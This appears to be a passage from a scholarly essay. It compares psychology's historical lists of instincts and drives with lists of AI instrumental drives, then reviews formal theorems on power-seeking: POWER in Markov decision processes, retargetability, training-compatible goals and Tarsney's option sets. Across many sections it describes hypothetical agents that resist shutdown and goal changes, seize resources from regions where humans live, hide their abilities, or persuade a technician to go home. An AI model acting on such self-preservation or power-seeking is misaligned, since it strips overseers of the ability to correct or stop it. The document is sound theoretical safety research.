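Butler eventually preferred two other drives, one for stimulation in general and one for changes in stimulation. His reason was that mice, rats and monkeys in a dark cage will repeatedly press a lever just to turn on a light for a moment. They can learn very little from this, so the evidence does not support calling the drive "curiosity", which implies wanting to learn. Some of his contemporaries argued that the drive for stimulation was the general one, with hunger, thirst and sex as special cases. The same experiments therefore fitted one new drive, two or several, or a single general drive that included the old ones.

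### The charge of circularity

Suppose a psychologist says that a monkey plays with a puzzle because it has a manipulation drive. If the only evidence for the drive is that the monkey plays with puzzles, then "manipulation drive" is just another name for the playing and doesn't explain it.

An earlier generation had made the same complaint about instincts. The blog post *animal drives some notes on word magic* (2014) quotes the psychologist Edwin Holt, who joked that a man who twiddles his thumbs must have a thumb-twiddling instinct, and a man who doesn't must have a "thumb-not-twiddling instinct". Holt called this "word magic". His joke implies that such explanations are circular and also that they predict nothing, because a theorist who can name an instinct for any behaviour and another for its opposite can never be wrong.

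Knight Dunlap, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, had raised related objections in 1919. Herrnstein (1972), in *Nature as Nurture*, quotes his example of a writer who posits a "pugnacious instinct" and then concludes that there will always be wars. Dunlap also considered a lion that chases a deer and later chases a mate. If the lion makes the same movements both times, a psychologist who says it has a predatory instinct and an amatory one has sorted the chases by purpose without discovering anything new about the lion. Dunlap thought that whether there is a "moral instinct" depends on "the plan of the author", meaning whether the author finds it useful to group certain effects as moral.

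In 1924, the sociologist Luther Lee Bernard published a census, in *Instinct*, of the instincts that other writers had proposed. He and his assistants searched hundreds of books, mostly published since 1900. The books covered psychology, sociology, economics, history and other fields, and included a few novels. Bernard counted 14,046 cases by 412 authors and sorted them into 5,759 types. The entries included a newspaper instinct, an instinct to get up in the morning, an instinct that leads monkeys to throw away empty eggshells, and an instinct "to avoid eating the apples that grew in one's own orchard." Bernard thought that most of the entries were not instincts.

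Bernard also noticed that the list kept growing almost as fast with each new author he read. In collecting instincts, he wrote, there seemed to be "no law of diminishing returns." A useful test for any list is whether new entries become rarer as the search continues. A birdwatcher who keeps visiting the same wood soon stops finding new species, because the wood contains only so many. If 412 authors had been describing a fixed set of instincts, new ones should have become rare long before he finished.

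Bernard also had trouble counting instincts because he had no clear unit. He wasn't sure that the "hoarding instinct", the "collecting instinct" and the "instinct of acquisition" were the same thing, since fighting or play can also turn into a habit of piling things up. One part of his census, covering general groups of instincts, had 849 types. He condensed them to 504 and then to 325, but thought the second reduction lost real differences.

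Bernard blamed this on how writers described instincts. They usually named the end an activity served and left out what set it off and what the animal then did. He cited the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who had written that instincts could be classified by their function, by the response they end in, by the situation that starts them or by their origin. Classifying by function was the most common. But an activity can serve several ends and can share an end with other activities, so a list of ends can be divided up in many ways.

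"Instinct" soon went out of fashion. Herrnstein counted entries in the index of *Psychological Abstracts* under "instinct", "drive", "motivation" and "reinforcement". The share under "instinct" fell from 68% in 1927–1930 to 8% in 1955–1958. Herrnstein argued that the idea had survived under the new vocabulary of drives.

*Social Psychologists and the Method of the Instinctivists* (1927), an article in the journal *Social Forces*, found that social psychologists had replaced their lists of instincts with lists of wishes and desires. Each new list had 4 to 14 desires, and together they had at least 23 different ones. Only sex was on every list, and none of the psychologists gave a method by which they had discovered the desires. The article also pointed out that men had written every list and that women would probably have written different ones.

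Not every posited drive is circular, though. With hunger, an experimenter can choose how long to keep food from a rat and predict beforehand how hard it will work. Butler's visual drive passed a similar test. Experimenters shut monkeys in an empty, lit box for two, four or eight hours, and the longer a monkey had been inside, the more often it opened the door to look out.

Experimenters could also test rival accounts of exploration. Rats in a T-shaped maze tend to alternate between the two arms, either because they are attracted to what is new or because they are avoiding what is familiar. To find out which, experimenters held rats behind a glass door through which they could see one black arm and one white arm. They then took the rats out, replaced one arm so that both were the same colour, and let the rats choose. The rats had already seen both colours, so if they were only avoiding the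 familiar, they should have had no preference. Almost all went into the arm that had changed.

By the 1960s, psychologists had much better evidence for something like curiosity than they ever had for an instinct about apples. But these experiments didn't settle how many drives there were, because the monkeys in the box might have missed learning about the world or just missed stimulation.

### White's proposal of a single motive

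Psychologist Robert White's 1959 paper *Motivation Reconsidered* proposed that one motive, which he called effectance motivation, lies behind curiosity, play, exploration and the handling of objects. The satisfaction comes from having an effect on one's surroundings and getting better at it, and the result is competence. On this view, a monkey working a latch or a rat exploring a maze is finding out what it can do. White wrote that such activity "satisfies an intrinsic need to deal with the environment."

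White's motive did not depend on a shortage in the tissues. As Young and Brown describe it, the energy comes from the ordinary activity of living nerve cells, which doesn't need hunger or pain to set it off. White also argued on evolutionary grounds that an animal that explores and handles things when it is safe builds up knowledge and skills that might save its life later, when it is starving or in danger. The animal itself plays because playing is fun, not to prepare for those emergencies.

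Hebb had proposed a different single drive only a few years earlier: arousal, the general level of activation that a network in the brain stem maintains in the rest of the brain. Animals with low arousal look for more stimulation, while those with very high arousal try to reduce it. This would explain why people enjoy thrillers and risky sports but run from real danger. Hebb suggested that hunger, pain and sex might be different ways of raising the same general drive. His proposal had an advantage over the named drives because physiologists had found the network by studying the brain, not by watching animals explore. But he acknowledged that only some mild threats and puzzles are attractive, and that he had no rule for which ones.

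In the same decade, psychologists had two principles that each covered much of the list of new drives, one about having effects and the other about being stimulated. A principle can therefore cover a list without having produced it.

According to Ryan and colleagues, the psychologist Ernest Hilgard dated the "end of motivation as a field" to White's paper, because its ideas were so far outside the behaviourist theories of the time. They instead consider the paper the start of research on intrinsic motivation, the motivation to do something for its own sake.

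Psychologists doing that research soon needed more than one motive to explain their results. In the early 1970s, Edward Deci paid people for doing something they already found interesting and then watched what they did when they were free to choose. Rewards that people experienced as control made them less likely to carry on, while praise that made them feel competent did not. A need for competence couldn't explain this difference alone, so Deci also appealed to a need for autonomy, the sense of acting by one's own choice. Deci and Ryan (2000) described three basic psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of connection to other people). Other psychologists have proposed a need for self-esteem.

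White therefore succeeded in part. Competence could cover most of the separate drives to look, explore and handle things, but it did not account for everything people do for its own sake. It became one of three needs on a new list, which is far easier to defend than a list of 5,759 instincts.

### How the AI lists resemble psychology's

The AI lists fail Bernard's test for diminishing returns. New items have kept appearing since 2007, with no rule for when to stop.

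It is also easy to invent new drives. An accurate sense of time, for example, helps with a very wide range of final goals. The chess robot has to turn up for its games and avoid losing on time, a system that trades shares needs an accurate clock even more, and a system that proves theorems should know when its rented computers will be switched off. Timekeeping is not a heading on Omohundro's lists or Bostrom's, though one could say that it already comes under information, efficiency or technology. The same sort of argument would work for keeping spare parts, staying inconspicuous and having a good reputation. Readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* have proposed patience, caution and concern for reputation.

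Timekeeping also shows that the lists have no clear rule for what counts as one drive. Each drive is named for the end it serves, as instincts were in psychology, and this leads to the same difficulty. Suppose the chess robot pays its electricity bill a year in advance. The payment protects the robot from being cut off, secures a resource and, if it earns a discount, is efficient. Dunlap would say that there is only one act here and that the division into three drives comes from the classification. Omohundro's shifting treatment of replication is another example of this problem.

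Holt's joke about thumbs applies to AI drives too, because someone who waits to see what a system does can find an instrumental reason for almost anything. If a robot refuses to have checkers added to its goals, the refusal can be explained as preserving those goals. If it accepts, it may be signalling that it is a cooperative partner, which is one of Bostrom's exceptions to goal preservation. Similarly, concealing its abilities can be explained as avoiding opposition, and displaying them as deterring it.

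The temptation to name a drive after a behavior is stronger now that there are AI systems to observe. An evaluator who sees a language model interfere with a shutdown script and concludes that it has a self-preservation drive is reasoning as Harlow and his colleagues did about the puzzles. Alparslan and colleagues warn against reading goals into benchmark scores, which is in effect the old objection to naming drives.

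### Where the comparison breaks down

Psychologists usually posited a drive to explain behaviour they had already seen. Omohundro instead inferred the chess robot's drives from its goal and its ability to plan. We can check that the robot has this goal and ability without knowing whether it resists being unplugged, so the argument isn't circular.

It also predicts when the behaviour should not occur, as when a shutdown would bring the robot more wins later. Someone who posited a plug-guarding drive only because they had seen a robot guard its plug would have no reason to expect that exception. Predicting such exceptions is also the best answer to Holt's joke. Bostrom gives conditions for his exceptions, such as other agents being able to see the system's goals, so an observer who checks those conditions beforehand is making a real prediction.

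The two kinds of list also differ in why items are added. Psychologists added exploration, looking and handling because animals kept doing these things when they got nothing else out of them, so the behavior couldn't be explained as a means to another end. If Butler's monkeys had opened the door only when there was food behind it, hunger would have explained it, and nobody would have needed a visual drive. People add an item to an AI list, by contrast, when they find a way that it seems to lead to something else the agent wants.

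Long lists are less of a problem for AI than they were for psychology. Each of Bernard's 5,759 instincts, if real, would have been a separate inherited tendency, and it is hard to believe that anybody inherits so many. A single agent that plans well could do everything on Yudkowsky's 70-line list without a separate mechanism for each line.

But an argument made beforehand can still be wrong. The claim that animals explore because exploring leads to food was also a sensible argument about means and ends, and it failed when experimenters tested it on infant monkeys. Monkeys explore for other reasons, even though exploring is useful to them.

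The same could be true of AI systems. If training builds in a tendency because it was useful at the time, the system may keep it when it is no longer useful, as Butler's monkeys kept opening the door. The tendency would then be a drive in something like the psychologists' sense. Researchers would need separate evidence for each drive and would again face the old questions about how many there are. So the defence of the AI lists works well for an ideal planner but less well for a system whose inner workings nobody has examined.

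Even for an ideal planner, a list of drives is unlikely to be complete, but that may do no harm. A catalogue of useful tools is never complete either. People keep inventing new tools, and two shops may disagree about whether a set of screwdrivers is one item or twelve, but hammers are still useful. Likewise, each entry on the AI lists can be right or wrong regardless of how many others there are.

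An endless list can also come from a single principle. There is no last even number, but "divisible by two" generates all of them and settles whether any given number belongs. The open-list view therefore depends on the claim that no principle can settle the doubtful cases, and the continued growth of the lists doesn't establish that. "Useful for a wide range of final goals" doesn't settle whether timekeeping belongs, because it leaves open how wide the range must be and what to compare timekeeping with, but a more exact principle might settle it.

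How much it matters that a list is incomplete depends on what the list is for. Someone who wants to show that a chess robot could be dangerous needs only one or two good examples, such as survival and acquiring resources. But an engineer might try to make the robot safe by blocking each item on a list. A robot that can't copy itself, buy computers or disable its off switch might still persuade the technician to go home early, so the engineer would need a rule that covers items nobody has thought of yet.

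## The case for one principle: theorems about reward-maximising agents

A theorem could give the engineer such a rule. If one proof covered survival, resources and the other items, the engineer could use its conditions to decide the doubtful cases, without having to think of every item in advance. Since 2016, several researchers have published proofs that cover parts of the list. These proofs share the idea that extra options rarely hurt an agent and often help it, but they define options differently and make different assumptions about the agent.

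### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) wrote *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to answer people who thought powerful AI systems would leave humans alone. The physicist Frank Tipler, for example, had claimed that resources are too abundant for such systems to compete with us over them.

Their model universe consists of separate regions, each of which is in some state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region. It also has a pool of resources to divide among the regions, and its actions in a region depend on the resources it puts there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of its scores for the final state of each region:

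U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. Even an indifferent agent often has a reason not to ignore the region.

The proof uses a "cheap lunch", a plan that may tie up some resources for a while but eventually returns them and produces new ones. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually replace the energy used to make them. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch, and that the lunch would supply enough resources for a plan elsewhere that beats anything the agent could do without it. Then every optimal strategy involves taking resources from the region. The proof is short, because the agent gains elsewhere and nothing that happens in the region can lower its score.

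Another theorem covers agents that care slightly about the region. If the region's state can change the agent's total score by at most Δ, the agent still takes resources from it whenever doing so would gain more than Δ elsewhere.

The paper illustrates this with a toy universe made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or burnt out. Burning a bit destroys it and releases one unit of energy, and flipping a bit uses one unit. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in region A, which starts as 000, and doesn't care about region B, which starts as 110. If it leaves B alone, the best it can do is burn one bit in A to flip another, for a score of 1. If it burns all three bits in B, it can turn A into 111 and score 3.

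An agent that did care about B would still interfere with it. It would never finish with two 0s there, because it could burn one and use the energy to flip the other. Benson-Tilsen and Soares imagined humans living in one of the regions, with their own preferences about its state. The agent is unlikely to leave that region as the humans would like, whether or not it cares about the region.

Resource acquisition follows directly from these theorems. They can also cover technology and space travel, because a "resource" in the model can be anything that makes new actions possible. A machine is a resource that turns other resources into something more useful, and a distant region is a place where the agent can do nothing until it has spent the resources needed to get there. The theorems support cooperation, which was on Waser's list, only conditionally. The agent trades when trading brings in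 more than taking things by force, so an agent much stronger than its neighbours may have no reason to trade.

The mathematics is easy, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares said their theorems would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's arguments obvious. The results depend mostly on the assumptions. In the model, extra resources never do harm, and neither does delay, because only the final state matters. The model therefore doesn't cover Gallow's agent, which wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible.

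The theorems also cover only agents that could use the extra resources, and they don't give the proportion of goals for which this is true. Bostrom's thesis is about a wide range of final goals, so a proof of it needs some way to count them.

### Markov decision processes and POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provided a way to count. It appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2021 and became the best-known formal result on the subject. It uses the standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards.

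That model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and a rule that gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its present state. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values future rewards. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value, so if γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards, and V*(s, γ) is that total when the agent starts in state s.

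Turner and colleagues kept the states, actions and probabilities fixed and varied the rewards. Each way of assigning rewards to states represents a different final goal. They then defined the power of a state as the average of what an agent could achieve from there, over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E means the average over randomly drawn reward functions, and R(s) is the reward for the present state. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in that state and can't change the reward it gets there. The fraction in front stops the measure from growing without limit, as the total reward would, when γ approaches 1.

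Suppose the chess robot is in a hallway at closing time. It can let a technician shut it down, or it can go to the library, the workshop or the chess club. Each choice is permanent. Each of these four end states has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The reward for shutdown measures how good that outcome is according to the robot's goal, not anything the robot enjoys while it is off.

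Once the robot is off, it has one possible future, with an average reward of 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. In the hallway, it can still choose the best of four end states. The highest of the four rewards averages 4/5, so the robot's POWER there is 4/5.

The robot will choose whichever end state has the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have it, so shutdown is best for one quarter of reward functions and staying on is best for the other three quarters. With n end states besides shutdown, staying on is best for n/(n + 1) of reward functions. If the building had 99 rooms, that share would be 99%.

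### Swapping rewards between states

The calculation assumes that the rewards are independent and come from the same distribution, which is a strong assumption about a robot's goals. Turner and colleagues used a more general argument based on swapping rewards between states.

Take a reward function that favours shutdown, such as the one in the first row below. Swapping shutdown's reward with each room's gives three new reward functions, all of which favour staying on.

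| Reward function | Shutdown | Library | Workshop | Chess club | Best end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | **10** | 6 | 3 | 1 | Shutdown |
| Swap with library | 6 | **10** | 3 | 1 | Library |
| Swap with workshop | 3 | 6 | **10** | 1 | Workshop |
| Swap with chess club | 1 | 6 | 3 | **10** | Chess club |

The same can be done for any other reward function that favours shutdown, and no two of them lead to the same new function. Of the 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four end states, 6 favour shutdown and 18 favour a room. Any four distinct numbers would give the same split.

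The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all its rearrangements. When Turner and colleagues wrote that something holds for "most" reward functions, they meant that within every orbit, at least as many rearrangements count for it as against it. Their theorem guaranteed only this, but they suspected that larger sets of options would produce larger majorities, and a later paper proved it.

The swapping argument covers cases that the earlier plug example could not. In that example, the robot gave up no options by staying on. In the hallway, shutdown is an outcome that none of the rooms offers, so some goals favour it. The argument still applies because it requires only that the larger set of options contain a *copy* of the smaller one, meaning that relabelling the states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger.

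In general, let F(s) be all the patterns of visits to states that an agent can bring about from s. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then for every discount rate

POWER(s, γ) ≥ POWER(s′, γ) for most reward functions.

Under similar conditions, the action that leads to the larger set is also optimal at least as often. For example, a robot crossing a room usually has a reason not to smash a vase straight away, because it can still smash the vase later but can't repair a smashed one.

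These conditions are hard to meet, because the patterns have to match step by step. Turner and colleagues proved a more widely applicable result for agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run. For such an agent, only where it can end up matters. If it could remain forever in any of several states, then for any given one of them, most reward functions lead it to end up elsewhere. Shutdown is one such state, and the agent can't leave it, so under most reward functions it has to avoid entering it. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while one who escapes can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Under most reward functions, escaping is better, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

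This formally derives two items on the lists, survival and keeping options open. Turner and colleagues did not derive resource acquisition. They conjectured that optimal agents with long horizons tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but said they did not yet understand when or why seeking POWER would disempower others.

Even within the model, going where POWER is highest isn't always the best policy. In one small environment from the paper, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is twice as likely to be optimal. POWER is based on the average of what an agent could achieve across goals, so a few goals that benefit greatly from a state can raise its POWER even if most goals are better served by going elsewhere. This resembles Gallow's distinction between having and pursuing. It also shows that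 the theorem isn't a tautology, because whether optimal agents seek POWER depends on the environment.

"Most" here means a majority when every rearrangement is counted equally, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that some rearrangements are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good one. A robot whose own rewards favour shutdown will shut down, whatever the rearranged rewards would favour. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) turns this point into a general objection.

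### Agents that do not maximise

Few real systems find optimal policies in complicated environments. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the argument also holds for agents that aren't optimal, as long as changing an agent's target can change what it does.

They considered any decision procedure that takes some parameter, such as a utility function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if, whenever the parameter makes it favour A, some rearrangement of the parameter makes it favour B. Suppose there are n such rearrangements, and they never produce the same result twice. Then in every orbit,

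(number of parameters favouring B) ≥ n × (number favouring A).

This gives the general form of the n/(n + 1) result, in which at least that share of each orbit favours B, apart from ties. In the hallway, A contains only shutdown, B contains the three rooms, and n is 3.

Turner and Tadepalli used a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes: dying, eating a cherry and eating an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. They compared four kinds of agent:

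- A maximiser, which chooses the best outcome, survives in four of the six cases.
- A minimiser, which chooses the worst outcome, also survives in four.
- A Boltzmann-rational agent, which usually chooses better outcomes but sometimes makes mistakes, favours survival in four.
- A satisficer, which chooses at random among outcomes that are good enough, favours survival in two cases and is evenly split in the other four.

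The satisficer still fits the theorem because it never favours dying. Other rules that fit include drawing a few options at random and taking the best. A procedure that always chose to die, whatever its parameter, would not be retargetable, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

An agent that ignores its utilities and picks an outcome at random also fits the theorem, surviving two times out of three. This makes the theorem look more like a result about the number of outcomes in each set than one about intelligent agents. But the theorem still assumes that the agent can bring about the outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compared this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which requires being able to drive and is very different from turning the steering wheel at random.

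The theorem's implications also depend on what the agent is choosing between. In another video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts on a platform and can move left, right, up or down, or jump. Suppose that every move except going down is fatal. If an agent chooses by the reward attached to each move, the theorem implies that most reward functions lead it to one of the four fatal moves. If it chooses by where it will end up, most reward functions lead it safely down the ladder. So the theorem supports survival as a convergent goal only for agents that choose by outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli thought that agents that choose by the move itself were less worrying but also less useful.

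Turner and Tadepalli used the same game to argue that better training methods make agents more retargetable. Leaving the first room gives a player far more possible screens after 1,000 steps than staying does, so an agent that could reach any of them would leave under most reward functions. But DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to find the way out, so no choice of rewards could make it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, is probably retargetable in this way. Turner and Tadepalli suggested that the trained agents of 2022 similarly could not learn the complicated behaviour needed to resist shutdown, and that this was why they did not resist it.

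Applying this to real systems also requires assuming that training with different rewards gives a system different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Turner and Tadepalli called this speculation.

### Agents that learn a goal in training

The goals a system learns are also not a random sample of all possible goals, because training favours those that lead to good behaviour. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* whether the argument holds despite this objection.

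They considered all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training would be optimal, and called this the training-compatible goal set. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the developers reward an agent for reaching a coin that is always at the end of the level. The agent might learn to go for the coin or to go to the end of the level. Both goals produce the same behaviour during training, so both are in the set. They lead to different behaviour only when someone moves the coin, and in tests where this was done, trained agents have ignored the coin and run to the end.

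Now suppose the agent is in a situation it has never met before and can either shut down or carry on. Shutdown yields its reward once, but the agent can keep returning to some other states and collect a reward each time. If a goal favours shutdown, we can swap its reward for shutdown with its reward for one of these repeatable states. The agent then has a reason to carry on and collect the larger reward repeatedly. The swap doesn't change its behaviour in training, because neither state came up there, so the new goal is still in the training-compatible set.

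If n repeatable states allow such a swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set favour avoiding shutdown. The number of states that qualify depends on the discount rate, γ. The agent must be able to visit a state often and soon enough for the discounted visits to add up to more than one. If γ is 0.9, a state in which the agent can remain forever qualifies if it is at most 22 steps away. If γ is 0.99, the limit is 459 steps. Agents that care more about the future therefore avoid shutdown for a larger share of the compatible goals.

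The result needs several simplifying assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar listed:

- The agent learns a goal at all.
- Every goal in the training-compatible set is equally likely.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The agent cares enough about the future.
- From the new situation, the agent can't get back to any state that it visited in training.

Some of these assumptions matter a great deal. The ban on negative rewards excludes agents for which every available future is bad, and such agents would have a reason to shut down. The assumption that an agent can't get back to familiar states holds in CoinRun, but a household robot in an unfamiliar kitchen can usually return to a room it knows.

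The hardest assumption to defend is that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. It still treats the agent's goal as a random draw, but from the goals training has left open instead of from all possible goals. A training method might make some of these goals more likely than others, perhaps because they are simpler, and the proof doesn't show whether those goals are more or less likely to favour shutdown. The proof also requires that the shutdown state be new to the agent, so the theorem wouldn't apply if developers had shut the agent down during training and rewarded it for cooperating.

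### Goals and reasoning outside the environment

None of these models can express some of the most important items on the lists, such as goal preservation. In a Markov decision process, the reward function evaluates states but isn't part of any state, and it stays the same whatever the agent does. Suppose a programmer comes into the hallway to add checkers to the chess robot's goals. The model can include the programmer's footsteps and the door that the robot might lock, but not the change in the goals. The theorem therefore doesn't cover whether the robot should prevent that change, so goal preservation is neither an instance of the theorem nor a counterexample to it.

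POWER is calculated from optimal policies, the best that exist, whether or not a real agent could work them out, so it can be misleadingly high. For example, there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore also defined a version of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows.

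They illustrated it with an environment that has five end states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing about the environment acts at random and averages a reward of 1/2. Once it has learned how to reach the three easy end states, it averages 3/4, and once it can reach all five, 5/6. The agent has gained power by learning, although the environment has not changed.

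This is a good description of why self-improvement is useful. But the part of the model that improves, a function that takes a goal and returns a policy, is outside the environment. The agent has no action that upgrades it, so the theorem can't be used to compare upgrading with doing something else.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reported the same difficulty with their regions. They could represent death "only crudely", by adding a rule that the agent loses all its useful actions if certain regions enter certain states. They could represent faster thinking by letting the agent act only once every hundred turns until it acquired the right resources. They called such additions ad hoc and wanted a model in which the agent is part of its environment. With an added rule, the modeller decides in advance what the improvement does and how the agent gets it.

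The table shows how far the two kinds of model cover the main items on Bostrom's list.

| Item | Model with regions | Markov decision processes |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Only with an added rule | Theorem, if shutdown is a state with no way out |
| Resources | Theorem | Conjecture |
| Technology | A kind of resource | No separate result |
| Cognitive enhancement | Only with an added rule | Outside the environment |
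| Goal preservation | Outside the model | Outside the environment |

The theorems derive the drives to survive and acquire resources, but in different models, and neither model yields the whole list. Most of the results also assume rationality, as Omohundro's first list did.

### Turner's later assessment

Alexander Turner, the theorems' lead author, at first drew strong conclusions from them. In the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and that such an agent would very probably resist correction because most goals conflict with ours. The 2021 paper had been more cautious, warning that its results did not prove superintelligent agents would seek power.

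Turner soon came to think that the first paper had a deeper problem, because it treated reward as the thing that a trained agent tries to get. Suppose that programmers train the chess robot by rewarding it for wins. The rewards adjust the robot's neural network so that moves that led to wins become more likely. The result might be a robot that values winning, one that values capturing queens, or one that has good chess habits and no goal at all. This process doesn't ensure that the robot cares about the reward itself, so a theorem about the best policy for a reward function may not describe a robot trained with that function. Turner and Tadepalli warned about this in a footnote.

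Turner had earlier defended studying optimal policies as a simple case to understand before moving on to realistic ones. A critic replied that it was the wrong simple case, because an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need unlimited computing power and would be more like a cheat sheet with the best answer to every situation than a skilled agent. Turner later agreed, and said that failing to listen had made the work much less useful. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that plan using an internal utility function, but considers the paper on retargetability a better guide to real training.

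On this reading, the theorems support convergence for agents that already plan towards some goal, but they don't show that training produces such agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why AI systems might resist human override, describes power-seeking as proved for optimal policies under symmetry assumptions and for learned goals under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions. It similarly leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost.

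Researchers have since tried to remove some of the theorems' assumptions. Tarsney objected that a theorem that makes strong assumptions about an agent's goals or environment gives only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of both, and proved results that compare option sets directly.

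## The case for one principle: deriving survival, information and resources from wider options

Tarsney made the most direct attempt to unify the listed drives under one idea, that an agent does better with a wider range of options. His results assume less than the theorems about reward do. The agent only needs preferences about final outcomes and the ability to act on them. It doesn't have to collect rewards over time, and its world doesn't have to consist of regions or repeating states.

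### Decision trees and random agents

Tarsney's model is a decision tree with a finite number of branching points. At some points the agent chooses which branch to follow, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. For the chess robot, the tree might start with the robot's choice of opening, continue with the opponent's unpredictable reply, and end in a win, a draw or a loss.

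A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might face, and each strategy produces one of the lotteries in the agent's option set. When an expected utility maximiser chooses between two branches, it compares the best lottery available after each. Tarsney can therefore treat an agent's instrumental goals as its preferences between positions in the tree.

An outcome can include any detail the agent cares about. Gallow's agent, which wants to deliver milk as soon as possible, fits this model because "milk at nine" and "milk at ten" can be separate outcomes.

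Tarsney represented ignorance about an agent's final goals with a random agent, whose utility function comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- **Symmetry.** Swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely.
- **Regularity.** Every range of utility functions, however narrow, has some chance of containing the agent's.
- **Non-uniformity.** There is zero probability that the agent values all outcomes equally, since such an agent would have no goal.

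Unlike the calculation about the robot in the hallway, the conditions don't require the utilities to be independent of each other. For example, the distribution could consist mostly of agents that like nearly every outcome.

A ranking of positions can then be a convergent instrumental goal in three senses, each of which must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. The ranking is *weakly* convergent if a random agent choosing between two positions is at least as likely to pick the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to pick the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent picks it with probability 1.

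### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney considers an agent more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He defines "wider" in four ways, which satisfy different forms of convergence.

| Kind of power | Position A gives more power than position B if | Weak | Strict | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A's option set contains all of B's and more | Yes | Yes | No |
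| Interiority | B's option set lies inside A's, with room on every side | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion would hold if B's outcomes were relabelled | Yes | No | No |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority would hold if B's outcomes were relabelled | Yes | Yes | No |

Every lottery over a win, a draw and a loss can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners are the three certain results. Every option set is then a region of the triangle or a single point.

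Suppose A's region includes B's and extends beyond it. No agent can do worse with A, because the best lottery in B is also in A. To show that some agents do better, take a lottery that is in A but not in B. Agents can randomise between strategies, so option sets have no holes or dents, and we can draw a straight line that separates this lottery from all of B. Some utility function scores everything on the lottery's side of the line above everything on B's side. Slightly different utility functions would still favour the lottery, so A is better for a whole range of utility functions. By regularity, that range has a positive probability. All other agents either prefer A or are indifferent and choose at random, so a random agent picks A more than half the time.

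This convergence is strict but not absolute, because some agents may have no use for the extra lotteries. For instance, the robot that wanted to lose gained nothing from staying plugged in.

Interiority removes this exception. An agent with a goal prefers some outcomes to others. Interiority means that A contains every lottery close to the agent's favourite in B, including one that moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The agent prefers that lottery to anything in B, so every agent with a goal chooses A.

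Tarsney acknowledged that either relation will rarely if ever rank real options, because almost every action closes off something that another would have left open. The two permuted relations allow for such trade-offs because they don't depend on *which* outcomes an agent can bring about.

One of Tarsney's examples, adapted to chess, shows the problem with ignoring this. The robot can commit to the sharp opening, with a 1/2 chance of a win and a 1/3 chance of a draw, or it can keep open a choice between the cautious opening (1/3 and 1/2) and a very cautious one (1/6 and 2/3). Each opening has a 1/6 chance of a loss. Swapping wins and draws turns the sharp opening into the cautious one, so the position that keeps the choice open has more power in the sense of permuted inclusion. But a robot will commit to the sharp opening if it prefers wins to draws, and will keep the choice open if it prefers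 draws. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so the extra option doesn't change the odds that it keeps the choice open.

Permuted interiority makes a difference, but the difference can be small. Suppose one position gives the robot an 80% chance of winning and a 10% chance each of a draw and a loss. Another gives it an 80% chance of a draw and a 10% chance each of a win and a loss, but lets it shift 5 percentage points of probability from any result to any other. If the robot's utilities for the three results are independent and uniformly distributed, it will choose the second position with probability 11/21, or about 52%. Tarsney gave no such figures because they depend on the distribution of utilities, and left them for later work.

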